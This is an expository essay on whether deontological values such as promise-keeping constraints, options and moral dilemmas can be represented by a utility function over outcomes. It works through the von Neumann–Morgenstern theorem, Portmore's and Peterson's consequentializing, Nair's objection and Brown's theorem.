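# Can non-consequentialist human values be represented by a utility function over outcomes?

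## What is being asked: values, outcomes and utility functions

A utility function assigns one real number to each outcome that an agent might bring about. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe what people want and what it would be rational for them to choose. A rational agent chooses the act whose outcome has the highest number or, when the outcome is uncertain, the highest average number, weighted by probability. This works well for someone who cares only about results, but most people also care about what they themselves do to get a result, whose rights they respect along the way and whether the procedure was fair. Philosophers disagree about whether a single function over outcomes can represent these values.

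Suppose Abe, Bert and Carl have each made a promise. Bert and Carl will break theirs if Abe keeps his, and keep theirs if he breaks his. The two outcomes are otherwise alike in every important way. Many people think Abe should keep his promise. The case comes from *Consequentializing*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on attempts to turn non-consequentialist moral theories into consequentialist ones.

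Simply counting broken promises gives the opposite answer. If each one scores −1, keeping his promise comes to −2 and breaking it comes to −1, so Abe should break it. Raising the penalty to −1,000 only widens the gap, because two broken promises are still twice as bad as one. So people who think Abe should keep his promise cannot think so just because broken promises are bad.

### Kinds of value

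According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. In Bentham's utilitarianism, the best-known version, one outcome ranks above another if it contains more pleasure on balance. A consequentialist value, such as a reduction in pain, affects choice only through the ranking of outcomes. A deontic value, such as keeping one's word, attaches to the act itself or to the agent's relation to the people it affects. Deontic values are reflected in verdicts, which are judgements that an act is required, permitted or forbidden.

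Common-sense morality contains at least three sorts of deontic value, which David McNaughton and Piers Rawling set out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011). One is a constraint, a ban on an act that holds even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind. Abe is under a constraint if the common view of his case is right. A starker example is that a person may not kill one innocent to stop somebody else from killing two. Another sort is a special obligation, a duty to particular people because of their relationship to the agent, such as a mother's duty to look after her daughter's interests.

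An option is a permission to do less than the best. Suppose you have two painkillers and your tolerance is so high that you need both to relieve your moderate pain. Two strangers in equal pain need one tablet each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think you may take them yourself. Options also let you help others at a greater loss to yourself. You may give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache when your own headache is severe, even though taking it yourself would relieve more pain.

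Independently of these distinctions, a value is agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aim, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. "Promote the general welfare" is neutral, while "promote your own welfare" is relative, since your aim is then your welfare and mine is mine. The difference is easy to miss because almost any value comes in both forms. McNaughton and Rawling point out that someone who values parental care in the neutral way ought to neglect her own children whenever this would increase the total amount of parental care. Similarly, if Abe's breaking a promise would lead to more promises being kept overall, he should break it if the aim is that people keep their promises, but not if each person's aim is to keep his own.

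Agent-relative values can be consequentialist, although some writers distinguish consequentialism from its rivals roughly by whether the values are agent-relative. An egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for him and picks the highest, which makes him an act-consequentialist in the sense above, even though his aim is entirely agent-relative. A utility function can represent his values without special difficulty, but it will differ from his neighbour's. So the fact that Abe's concern is with his *own* promise does not by itself prevent a utility function from representing it.

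The meaning of "outcome" matters more. Utilitarians have tended to include only what an act causes, since that covers the pleasures and pains they care about. Most writers in this debate now use the word broadly, to mean everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. If Abe breaks his promise, the outcome then includes the fact that he broke it. Two narrower notions are also useful. The final state is how things stand after the act, leaving out how they came about, and the history is the whole sequence of acts and states up to and including the final state. Where it is not settled what would happen, an act has a prospect (a probability distribution over outcomes) instead of a single outcome.

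On the broad reading, Abe's two outcomes differ in who broke a promise as well as in how many people did. Abe could therefore rank the outcome in which he kept his word above the other, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. The general method for rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes starts from this observation. How much more is needed to turn a ranking into a utility function depends on what the numbers mean.

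### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

An ordinal utility function assigns numbers that give only the order of an agent's preferences. In an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. These preferences can be represented by the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally well by 100, 0 and −8. For any finite set of alternatives, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and never prefers in a circle.

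Ordinal utilities are no use for decisions under risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with a short example. One prospect is an even chance between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is an even chance between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But the 5 could just as well be a 10, since that leaves all four outcomes in the same order. The second average is then 5, so the second prospect looks better, although nothing about the agent has changed.

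Averaging utilities sensibly requires cardinal utility, which gives the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their ranking. Temperature is the usual comparison. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and this is still true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but that is enough to make it meaningless to call 20°C "twice as warm" as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

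In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that utility could be cardinal. If a person picks tea over coffee, we learn that they prefer tea, but it is hard to see how we could learn by how much from any number of such choices. In 1926, Frank Ramsey found a way to measure this using the choices people make when they are unsure what they will get.

Suppose a traveller ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust *p* until she does not mind which she gets. If this happens at *p* = 3/4, the lottery's expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of its utilities, is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has a utility of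 3/4. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility, but she might not. In work published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow the procedure to succeed.

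Start with a finite set of outcomes and an agent who has preferences over all the prospects that one can build from them. Write *A* ≿ *B* if she ranks *A* at least as high as *B*, and *A* ~ *B* if she is indifferent. Write *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* for the prospect that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise, where *A* and *C* may themselves be prospects. If a lottery has further lotteries as prizes, only the final probabilities matter to her. (Some textbooks, Schwarz's among them, list this last assumption as a separate condition called reduction.) The four conditions are:

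- Completeness: she can compare any two prospects. For all *A* and *B*, either *A* ≿ *B* or *B* ≿ *A*.
- Transitivity: her rankings carry over. If *A* ≿ *B* and *B* ≿ *C*, then *A* ≿ *C*.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as a middling one. If *A* ≿ *B* ≿ *C*, there is a probability *p* such that *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ~ *B*.
- Independence: whatever two prospects have in common makes no difference to how they compare. For all *A*, *B* and *C*, and every *p* above 0 and up to 1, *A* ≿ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≿ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

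None of these conditions is trivial. Completeness seems harmless when comparing investment portfolios, but much less so when choosing between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Many people think continuity is false when they imagine risking their life for ten dollars, yet they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a tiny risk of being run over. Someone who would refuse any chance of a forbidden act, however small the chance or large the gain, has preferences that violate continuity.

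The words "exactly when" in independence are also needed. Suppose a man hates the certainty of breaking a promise but is indifferent between all prospects that leave him some chance of keeping it. His preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and adding a common element to two prospects never reverses his ranking of them. Yet no utility function represents his preferences. If keeping the promise had a higher number than breaking it, he would have to prefer a 90 per cent chance of keeping it to a 10 per cent chance, but he is indifferent between them. The two-way condition excludes his preferences because he is indifferent between surely keeping his promise and a fifty-fifty chance of keeping it, so he would have to be indifferent between keeping and breaking it, which he is not.

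The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any two prospects *L* and *M*,

*L* ≿ *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*), where EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*Oₙ*),

and *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities that *L* gives to the outcomes *O*₁ to *Oₙ*. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Any other function *u*′ that does the same job is related to it by *u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

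The proof applies the holiday method to every outcome. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some lottery over the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, she can swap each outcome in a prospect for its matching lottery without changing the prospect's place in her ranking. After all the swaps, only the best and the worst outcomes are left, and the overall chance of the best is *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + … + *pₙu*(*Oₙ*). She prefers whichever prospect makes that chance larger.

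The method can show how much weight Abe gives to a constraint. Suppose the best outcome is that all three men keep their promises (utility 1) and the worst is that all three break them (utility 0). Suppose also that Abe's answers to questions about lotteries give a utility of 0.75 to the outcome in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs, and 0.4 to the outcome in which he alone breaks his. Then he will keep his promise in the original case. Now suppose he has a third option, with an even chance that all three keep their promises and an even chance that he alone breaks his. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is less than 0.75, so he still prefers to keep his promise for certain. If the outcome in which he alone breaks his promise had a utility of 0.6, the third option's expected utility would be 0.8 and he would choose it, although he would still rank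 the four outcomes in the same order.

The theorem is easy to overinterpret, partly because it doesn't limit what counts as an outcome. The set of outcomes could contain only final states, or it could distinguish a lie the agent tells from a lie somebody else tells, and the mathematics would be the same. This makes Abe's preferences easy to represent, perhaps suspiciously easy, because with fine enough descriptions it is hard to see whose preferences could *not* be represented.

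The probabilities are also open to interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, like those of a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the formalism does not require this reading, and that many theorists use degrees of belief instead. The relation ≿ can likewise describe a person's tastes or a moral theory's ranking of prospects from most to least choiceworthy.

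The numbers need not measure goodness either. Abe's 0.75 reflects the odds at which he would gamble, and concluding that the outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best in any other sense takes a further argument. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in its argument from the theorem to the principle that rational agents maximise expected utility, treats the claim that the constructed function is the agent's *true* utility function as a separate premise. Nor do the numbers support comparisons between people. Bert might have the same numbers as Abe while caring far less about which outcome occurs, since each man's 0 and 1 are only the ends of his own scale.

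Finally, someone whose preferences meet the conditions ranks prospects *as if* she were maximising *u*, but *u* need not cause her choices or enter her thinking. Most philosophers think of preferences as judgements that explain what people choose, while some economists treat them as a summary of the choices themselves. On both views, the function is built from the preferences. Expected utility theory also cannot express the reasons behind a preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges in its discussion of rational desire.

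### Four senses of "represented"

The question of whether a utility function can represent Abe's values is therefore several questions, and a person could sensibly answer yes to some and no to others.

The least demanding version of the question is about verdicts when the facts are certain. To consequentialize a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the highest-ranked available outcome always gives the same verdicts as the theory. For Abe's choice alone, this only requires ranking the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which he breaks it. Defenders of the project usually make the much stronger claim that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts in every possible world. Even this claim concerns only which acts are required, permitted or forbidden.

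A utility function must also give an outcome the same number on every menu, a menu being the set of alternatives open to the agent in a single choice. A ranking that fits one choice may not fit the next. For example, a buyer might compare cars by whichever feature stands out in the pair before him. He prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. Each pair can be ranked separately, but no single ranking fits all three, because A's number would have to be lower than B's, B's lower than C's, and C's lower than A's. The philosopher John Broome would reply that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on what it is compared with, so the comparison either changes the car's description or has no effect on its desirability. If moral verdicts can vary as the buyer's preferences do, finding a ranking that matches them in each choice will not produce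 a utility function that matches them all.

Risk makes the requirements stricter again. Abe will seldom *know* that Bert and Carl are going to break their promises. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that they will, a ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen doesn't settle what he should do. He needs cardinal utilities, and his values have to meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Some philosophers consequentialize mainly to handle risk. Seth Lazar, whose own moral theory is deontological, wants to apply it to situations in which the agent has imperfect information, and he calls his interest in consequentializing "purely instrumental" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Finding a utility function that handles risk would also settle the two easier questions, because a sure outcome is a prospect with a probability of 1 and its utility stays the same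 from menu to menu.

Representing these values with a utility function would not settle why Abe ought to keep his promise. People who think he should will probably say that he gave his word to someone. On the consequentialist counterpart of their view, breaking the promise is wrong because the outcome in which he breaks it ranks lower than the one in which he keeps it. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, who favour consequentializing for practical purposes, accept that the rewritten theory may get the verdicts right but misrepresent, or at least obscure, the original explanation. That may be a small loss for someone who only wants to predict what Abe will do, or to advise him when the facts are unclear. It is a greater loss for a moral theorist, because the explanation is a large part of what she wants.

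## The case for yes: write what matters into the outcome

Several philosophers, including James Dreier, Jennie Louise, Douglas Portmore and Martin Peterson, hold that every plausible moral theory can be consequentialized, though they want different things from the project. Portmore finds compelling the utilitarian idea that you may always bring about the outcome you have most reason to prefer, and he wants to keep it while avoiding the verdicts that put people off utilitarianism. Dreier and Louise want to show that the line between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant. They regard the two kinds of theory as different notations for the same moral view, much as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. Peterson thinks the translation makes non-consequentialist theories more precise.

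### The recipe

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a general recipe in which anything that bears on whether an act is right, according to the theory, is treated as bearing on how outcomes rank. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, had already suggested more briefly that we find the features of an act that matter and "build them into the consequences".

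A Kantian might think that lying is always wrong. To represent her view, we first list the features that make an act wrong on it, which in this case is only that the act is a lie. We then count that feature as part of the outcome, so if she lies, the outcome includes her having told a lie, even if nobody finds out or suffers from it. Finally, we rank the outcomes by her verdicts, putting any outcome in which she lies below any in which she doesn't. An act-consequentialist who uses this ranking will tell the truth whenever the Kantian would.

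The recipe also works for theories that look even less like utilitarianism. If acts are right because God wills them, and God wills us to obey the Ten Commandments, then the consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent obeys the commandments above outcomes in which he breaks one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For virtue ethics, Peterson (2008) suggests in *The Asymmetry Argument* comparing what the agent brings about, and the state of mind that led to it, with what a fully virtuous person would have done.

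The main reason to expect the recipe to work in general is that "outcome" has a broad meaning. When two acts differ morally, some fact must make the difference, such as a promise made last year, the agent's motive, or who does the killing. The outcome includes that fact, so a ranking can take account of it. This holds even for facts about the past. Peterson borrows Derek Parfit's point that a consequentialist can think it bad for people to be punished for crimes they did not commit. Similarly, if someone promises a dying friend to honour her memory and then ignores the promise, the outcome contains a broken promise, although nobody's well-being has changed.

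So we can always write more into the outcome. The method can still fail if no ranking could produce the verdicts, for example if A is judged better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

### Copying verdicts or revising them

Portmore describes two ways to arrive at the ranking. One, the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, copies every verdict of the original theory. It ranks the outcome of each permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. If the theory also counts some acts as morally better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes higher by the same degree. Someone who follows it never has to ask whether the ranking is plausible in itself.

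The Coherentist Procedure holds fixed only the principle that one act is morally better than another exactly when its outcome ranks higher. Everything else is open to revision, including opinions about which outcomes a person ought to prefer. People's opinions about what to prefer are partly independent of their opinions about what anyone should do. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. A father whose child is in the smaller group might think that Sergio ought to save the larger group, but that he himself ought to hope Sergio saves the smaller one.

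The procedures give different results when these opinions conflict with the theory. Suppose that, on some theory, a mother does better to turn her daughter in to the police, but most of us think she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. The Footian Procedure ranks the outcome in which she turns her daughter in higher, because its ranking follows the theory. On the Coherentist Procedure, we might instead decide that the theory was wrong about what the mother should do.

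Portmore wants a view he can believe, so revising the theory may well give him a better one. But the revised theory no longer represents the values he started with. The Footian Procedure is the one to use for asking whether a utility function can represent the values people already have.

### Abe's promise in numbers

Counting every broken promise as −1 gave the wrong verdict for Abe because it ignored *whose* promise it was. That feature needs its own entry in the outcome. Give −10 for each promise that Abe breaks and −1 for each promise that anybody else breaks:

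*u*(outcome) = −10 × (promises Abe breaks) − 1 × (promises others break)

If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs and the total is −2. If he breaks it, they keep theirs and the total is −10. He therefore keeps it. Bert needs a different function, one that assigns −10 to breaking his own promises. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers that vary from agent to agent still measure value.

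The function also covers cases that nobody has mentioned yet. It implies that Abe should keep his promise if nine other people would break theirs as a result, but break it if eleven would. Changing the −10 moves this limit, but someone who thinks there is no limit will need something other than an ordinary number.

Any penalty greater than 2 gives the right verdict in the original case, so the choice of 10 is arbitrary there. The size of the penalty matters once Abe is unsure of the facts. Suppose he can't remember whether he made a promise and thinks the chances are even. Bert and Carl will still break their promises unless he does the act he may have promised not to do. If he holds back, he gets −2 for certain. If he goes ahead, he is equally likely to get −10 or 0, which averages −5, so he should hold back. With a penalty of 3, going ahead averages −1.5, so he should go ahead.

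### From order to quantity

Peterson illustrates how little verdicts provide by imagining what Brutus might do about Caesar. Murdering him is forbidden, and so is doing nothing, so each gets a 0. Putting him in prison is permissible and gets a 1, as does forcing him to resign. Kindly asking him to resign would go beyond what duty requires and gets a 2. These numbers are only ordinal. (An agent who always had to choose the highest number would also have to ask kindly, although prison is supposed to be permissible. Peterson's remedy is to let consequentialists permit any act whose outcome is good enough.)

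Portmore and Campbell Brown think a consequentializer needs only an ordinal ranking. Peterson disagrees, partly because of risk. He adds that rule-consequentialists judge an act by how acts of its type turn out on average, and averages require cardinal numbers. Planning a series of choices also requires them, because one has to know whether two fairly good acts together achieve more than a single excellent one.

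Graham Oddie and Peter Milne try to supply the missing numbers in *Act and value* (1991). They count a moral theory as consequentialist if it meets three conditions. First, the theory assigns values to states of affairs. Second, an act's value depends only on the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes, with further conditions that make this value the act's expected utility. Third, an act's moral status depends only on its value.

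Their theorem applies to a finite number of agents and times but allows infinitely many possible worlds. At each world and time, an agent has finitely many available acts, each with finitely many possible outcomes, and there is one correct probability distribution over those outcomes. A moral theory sorts the acts into a finite number of categories, such as right and wrong. However it sorts them, we can assign real numbers to outcomes so that an act is in the highest category exactly when no alternative has a greater expected value.

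For one agent facing one choice, the reason to expect a result like this is simple. On the broad reading, each outcome includes the act that led to it, so no two alternatives share an outcome. We can therefore assign a utility of 1 to every possible outcome of a permitted act and 0 to every possible outcome of a forbidden one. Permitted acts then have an average utility of 1 and forbidden acts an average of 0, whatever the probabilities are.

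This also shows why the theorem is less useful than it sounds. Lazar hopes to learn which risky acts are permitted by consequentializing, but we had to know that before we could assign the numbers.

Another objection, from Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, is that the theorem assumes too little about goodness. Suppose we always have most reason to do what has the *worst* expected outcome. The same mathematics would supply a ranking of outcomes that makes this proposal fit our verdicts. But we have more reason not to punch John in the face than to punch him, so the proposal could be correct only if not punching him had the worse outcome, and it doesn't. Oddie and Milne have shown what values outcomes would need for consequentialism to give the right verdicts, but not whether outcomes have those values.

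Nair develops the point with a case in which two people, A and B, have each hired three assassins. Each has a button that calls off some of the killers. If neither presses, each is responsible for one murder. If both press, each is responsible for two. If only one presses, that person is responsible for none and the other for three. Whatever B does, A will be responsible for fewer murders if he presses, so on the common view of constraints he should press, and the same is true of B. A single ranking of outcomes can match both verdicts only if the outcome in which both press ranks highest and the one in which neither presses ranks lowest. It would then rank four murders above two, although everyone, including A and B, ought to prefer two.

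The trouble here comes from using one function for both people. If we give A −10 for each of his own murders and −1 for each of B's, he scores as follows:

| | B does not press | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A does not press | −11 | −30 |
| A presses | −3 | −22 |

A should press in either case, and he still prefers the outcome in which neither presses (−11) to the one in which both do (−22). A matching utility function works the same way for B. So Nair's case counts heavily against the idea that constraints follow from a single ranking of outcomes by goodness, but much less against the idea that each person's values can be represented by a separate utility function.

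Peterson objects that Oddie and Milne's theorem rests on the assumption that every consequence has a real number as its value. Many non-consequentialists would reject this assumption. Some believe there are moral dilemmas in which neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good. Others, such as Robert Nozick, think that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it, but the difference between any two real numbers is finite.

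### Peterson's probabilities

Peterson therefore tries to derive cardinal numbers without assuming that all outcomes are comparable or that their differences are finite. He starts from the fact that we are never entirely sure how a moral theory applies to a real act. For example, you might be only 99 per cent sure that you promised the librarian you would return a book today, and so only 99 per cent sure that you ought to return it. Someone in a dilemma can likewise give each alternative some probability of being the better one.

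Peterson turns these probabilities into utilities using a theorem about choice that Duncan Luce published in 1959. Suppose a woman in a restaurant is choosing from two red wines and two white ones. Luce's axiom implies that her probability of picking any particular bottle is the same whether she chooses from all four at once or chooses a colour first and then a bottle. If she is indifferent at each stage, that probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

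In Peterson's version, P(*x*, *B*) is the probability that act *x* has the highest moral status on menu *B*. If *A* is a smaller menu drawn from *B*, P(*A*, *B*) is the probability that the highest act on *B* is one of those in *A*. The axiom is

P(*x*, *B*) = P(*x*, *A*) × P(*A*, *B*).

If the axiom holds for *B* and all the smaller menus within it, there is a positive function *u* such that P(*x*, *A*) equals *u*(*x*) divided by the sum of the utilities of the acts in *A*. To prove this, let *u*(*x*) be P(*x*, *B*) multiplied by any positive constant. By the axiom, P(*x*, *A*) is P(*x*, *B*) divided by P(*A*, *B*). Since only one act can come out highest, P(*A*, *B*) is the sum of P(*y*, *B*) over the acts *y* in *A*. The zero point of *u* is fixed, so it makes sense to say that one act has twice the utility of another.

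Suppose a man can return a library book, lend it to a colleague who badly needs it, or keep it for another week. He gives these options probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of being the right thing to do. Their utilities are then 5, 3 and 2, or any multiple of these. If the colleague leaves town and the man can no longer lend the book, the utilities of returning and keeping it must stay in the ratio 5 to 2, so their probabilities become about 71 and 29 per cent.

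But the man might reasonably think that if lending the book would have been best, returning it would have been next best. Once he can't lend it, the whole 30 per cent he gave to lending goes to returning it, and the probabilities become 80 and 20 per cent. These probabilities violate Luce's axiom, so he has no utilities of this kind. The axiom is therefore a substantial assumption about moral uncertainty, and Peterson's claim to have one method for every moral theory depends on it.

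Even when the axiom holds, the numbers do not measure how wrong an act is. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that she ought not to tell a certain white lie, and 99 per cent sure that she ought not to shoot a man who might be about to attack a crowd. In both cases the utilities of refraining and going ahead are in the ratio 99:1, although shooting an innocent man is far worse than telling a white lie. The ratio can also change with the evidence. If you find a note that makes you 99.9 per cent sure of your promise to the librarian, it rises from 99:1 to 999:1, although keeping the book is no worse than before.

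Peterson accepts some of this. He says that on his account, the conviction that murder is infinitely worse than not murdering becomes a probability close to one that you ought not to murder. That avoids infinite numbers, but it replaces a belief about how bad murder is with a belief about how likely it is to be wrong. It also makes the numbers unsuitable for calculating expected utility, because they already include your doubts about the facts, and weighting them by the probabilities of those facts would count the doubts twice. If you have no doubts, as in Abe's case, where we stipulate the facts, there are no utilities at all, because the forbidden act would have a probability of zero and Luce's function must be positive.

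Some philosophers deny that rightness comes in degrees. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, defends this view against Peterson's later work. But even if every act is either right or wrong, some wrong acts are worse than others, and anyone choosing between risking a lie and risking a death needs to know how much worse one is than the other.

### The reception on LessWrong

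The claim reached a wider audience through LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, where the user lukeprog posted *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*. The post discussed Peterson's argument that it seems better to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists can find room for rights, duties and virtues, while believers in these cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences.

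Several commenters were unimpressed. One pointed out that the translation also works in reverse, since "always choose the act with the most utility" is a rule someone could follow as a duty. Another replied that a rule only sorts acts into right and wrong, so it can't show that one act is twice as good as another. That reply assumes that the consequentialist's numbers do show this, but numbers we get by copying verdicts don't.

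Another commenter thought the whole result trivial, because you can represent any agent with a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent wants to do and 0 to everything else. He called this "as true as it is irrelevant". The criticism is fair to the Footian Procedure, but less fair to the −10/−1 function, which also applies to new cases and could give wrong answers about them.

The most detailed exchange was about whether one function can represent an agent over time. A commenter described a function that puts infinite weight on not lying now. A moment later, the agent needs a new function that puts infinite weight on not lying *then*, so no single function represents her over her whole life. If the original function also covered later lies, she might have to lie now to avoid lying in future. Another commenter answered that a function over complete histories could give minus infinity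 to every history in which she ever lies. Lying now would then gain her nothing, provided she could be certain of never lying. The difficulty remains with finite penalties, because under the −10/−1 function Abe should break one promise today if that will stop him from breaking two tomorrow.

Other commenters doubted that the exercise was useful. One said that much of consequentialism's appeal comes from its plausible goals, and that "minimise the lies told by me" is not a plausible ultimate goal. Another valued deontological rules because they protect against bias and overconfidence, and saw little use in turning them back into a calculation that people do badly. Someone replied that this was a point about how to make decisions, whereas Peterson's claim was about which moral theory is correct.

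One commenter did see a practical use in expressing every moral theory as a utility function, since this might make it easier for someone unsure which theory is true to weigh them against one another. But she would need to know how much is at stake according to each theory, and she can't learn that from copied verdicts or Peterson's probabilities.

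## Values whose structure no single ranking can match

A moral theory's verdicts may follow a pattern that no single ranking of outcomes could produce, however much detail we include in the outcomes. Brown (2011) identified these patterns in *Consequentialize This* to find out whether consequentialism has any content. If every moral theory were a version of consequentialism, "an act is right if it maximises the good" would mean no more than "an act is right if it is right".

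Brown makes the consequentializer's task as easy as he can. He lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise, and he asks only that a ranking match a theory's verdicts, not that it explain them. Even so, several familiar theories give verdicts that no single ranking can match.

### Brown's theorem

In Brown's model an outcome is an entire possible world. A choice consists of an agent *i* and a menu *A*, which is a finite set of worlds that *i* could bring about. A moral theory is a function *R* that picks out the set of permissible worlds, *Rᵢ*(*A*), for each agent and menu. Brown assumes that any agent can face any menu, but admits this is unrealistic, since nobody could choose never to have existed.

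A theory maximises a ranking if, for every agent and menu, the permissible worlds are exactly those that rank at least as high as everything else on the menu. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if it maximises exactly one complete and transitive ranking. He then states three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same worlds are permissible whoever is choosing. For all *i*, *j* and *A*, *Rᵢ*(*A*) = *Rⱼ*(*A*).
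- No moral dilemmas: every menu contains at least one permissible world. *Rᵢ*(*A*) is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong on one menu, then *y* is wrong on every menu that contains *x*.

The theorem is that a theory maximises exactly one complete ranking if and only if it meets all three conditions.

A theory that maximises a single ranking of worlds must have three properties. It is agent-neutral, because the ranking is the same for everyone. It allows no dilemmas, because every finite menu has at least one top-ranked world. And if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong on the same menu, then *x* ranks above *y*, so *y* is wrong on every menu that contains *x*.

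For the other direction, we build each agent's ranking from menus of two. We rank *y* at least as high as *x* if *y* is permissible when *x* and *y* are the only alternatives. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of the two is permissible, so the ranking is complete.

To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that *y* ranks at least as high as *x*, and *z* at least as high as *y*, but *z* does not rank at least as high as *x*. Then only *x* is permissible in a choice between *x* and *z*, so by dominance *z* is also wrong on a menu of all three. If *y* were permissible on that menu, dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, which it isn't, so *y* is wrong there too. Likewise, if *x* were permissible there, *y* would be wrong in a choice between *x* and *y*, which it isn't, so *x* is also wrong. All three are therefore wrong, which is a dilemma, and the conditions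 exclude dilemmas.

The ranking also matches the verdicts on larger menus. If *x* is permissible on a menu, nothing there can rank above it, because dominance would then make *x* wrong. If *x* is wrong, some other world on the menu is permissible and, by dominance, ranks above *x*. The permissible worlds are therefore exactly the top-ranked ones. No other ranking works, because it would order some pair of worlds differently and so give a different verdict when those two are the only alternatives.

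The proof uses agent neutrality only at the end, to extend one agent's ranking to everyone else. With finitely many outcomes, an ordinal utility function is a complete and transitive ranking written in numbers. So an agent has an ordinal utility function that matches a theory's verdicts on every menu exactly when the theory satisfies dominance and never puts that agent in a dilemma. Abe's −10/−1 function meets both conditions and violates only agent neutrality.

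### Moral dilemmas

*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine moral dilemma as a situation in which the agent does something morally wrong whatever she does, and blame or guilt is then appropriate. Dilemmas arise when absolute duties clash. If violating a right is always wrong, and a woman cannot avoid violating either her brother's rights or her sister's, then nothing she can do is permissible. No utility function matches this verdict, because it must either rank one of her two acts higher or rank them equally.

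*Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, by Suikkanen, describes a case in which David promises to call a friend at exactly five o'clock, forgetting that he has already promised to call his wife at exactly that time. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. Peter Vallentyne distinguishes two ways to understand such a case. It could be a prohibition dilemma, in which all three options are wrong, or an obligation dilemma, in which David ought to call his wife and also ought to call his friend. Maximising a utility function gives neither result, because if one option has the highest utility, David must choose it, and if several tie for highest, he may choose any of them.

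The restriction to finite menus matters. In one of Portmore's cases, God offers to make the world's total utility equal to any whole number an agent names. Whatever number she names, she could have named a higher one, so even a utilitarian must conclude that she acts wrongly. But David and the woman with the brother and sister each have only a few options.

Peterson thinks consequentialists can allow for dilemmas if they give up the assumption that rankings are transitive. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then every act has a better alternative and all three are wrong. But this cannot produce a dilemma between two acts, since each would have to outrank the other. It also gives a strange result in David's case, where calling nobody would have to outrank one of the calls. And no utility function can represent a circular ranking like the car buyer's.

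Peterson also suggests that the ranking may be incomplete, so that neither violating the brother's rights nor violating the sister's is at least as good as the other. If an act is permissible only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's, both acts are then wrong.

Brown replies that this is the wrong standard. He calls an outcome "greatest" if it is at least as good as every alternative, and "maximal" if no alternative is better. The two are equivalent when the ranking is complete, but not when it is incomplete. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later decide that Stonehenge is so different that neither is at least as impressive as the other. I still kept my promise, because nothing in Britain is *more* impressive than the cathedral. Brown argues that a maximal outcome is likewise one of the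 best, so a consequentialist has to permit it. Every finite menu contains at least one maximal outcome, so there are no dilemmas.

Dreier also finds it hard to see why two acts should both be wrong merely because neither ranks above the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concedes that consequentialists cannot accommodate prohibition dilemmas, but thinks that theories containing them are implausible. Brown agrees that dilemmas are implausible, and sees their exclusion as a point in consequentialism's favour. Neither reply helps someone who is sure that dilemmas exist and wants a utility function that represents her values.

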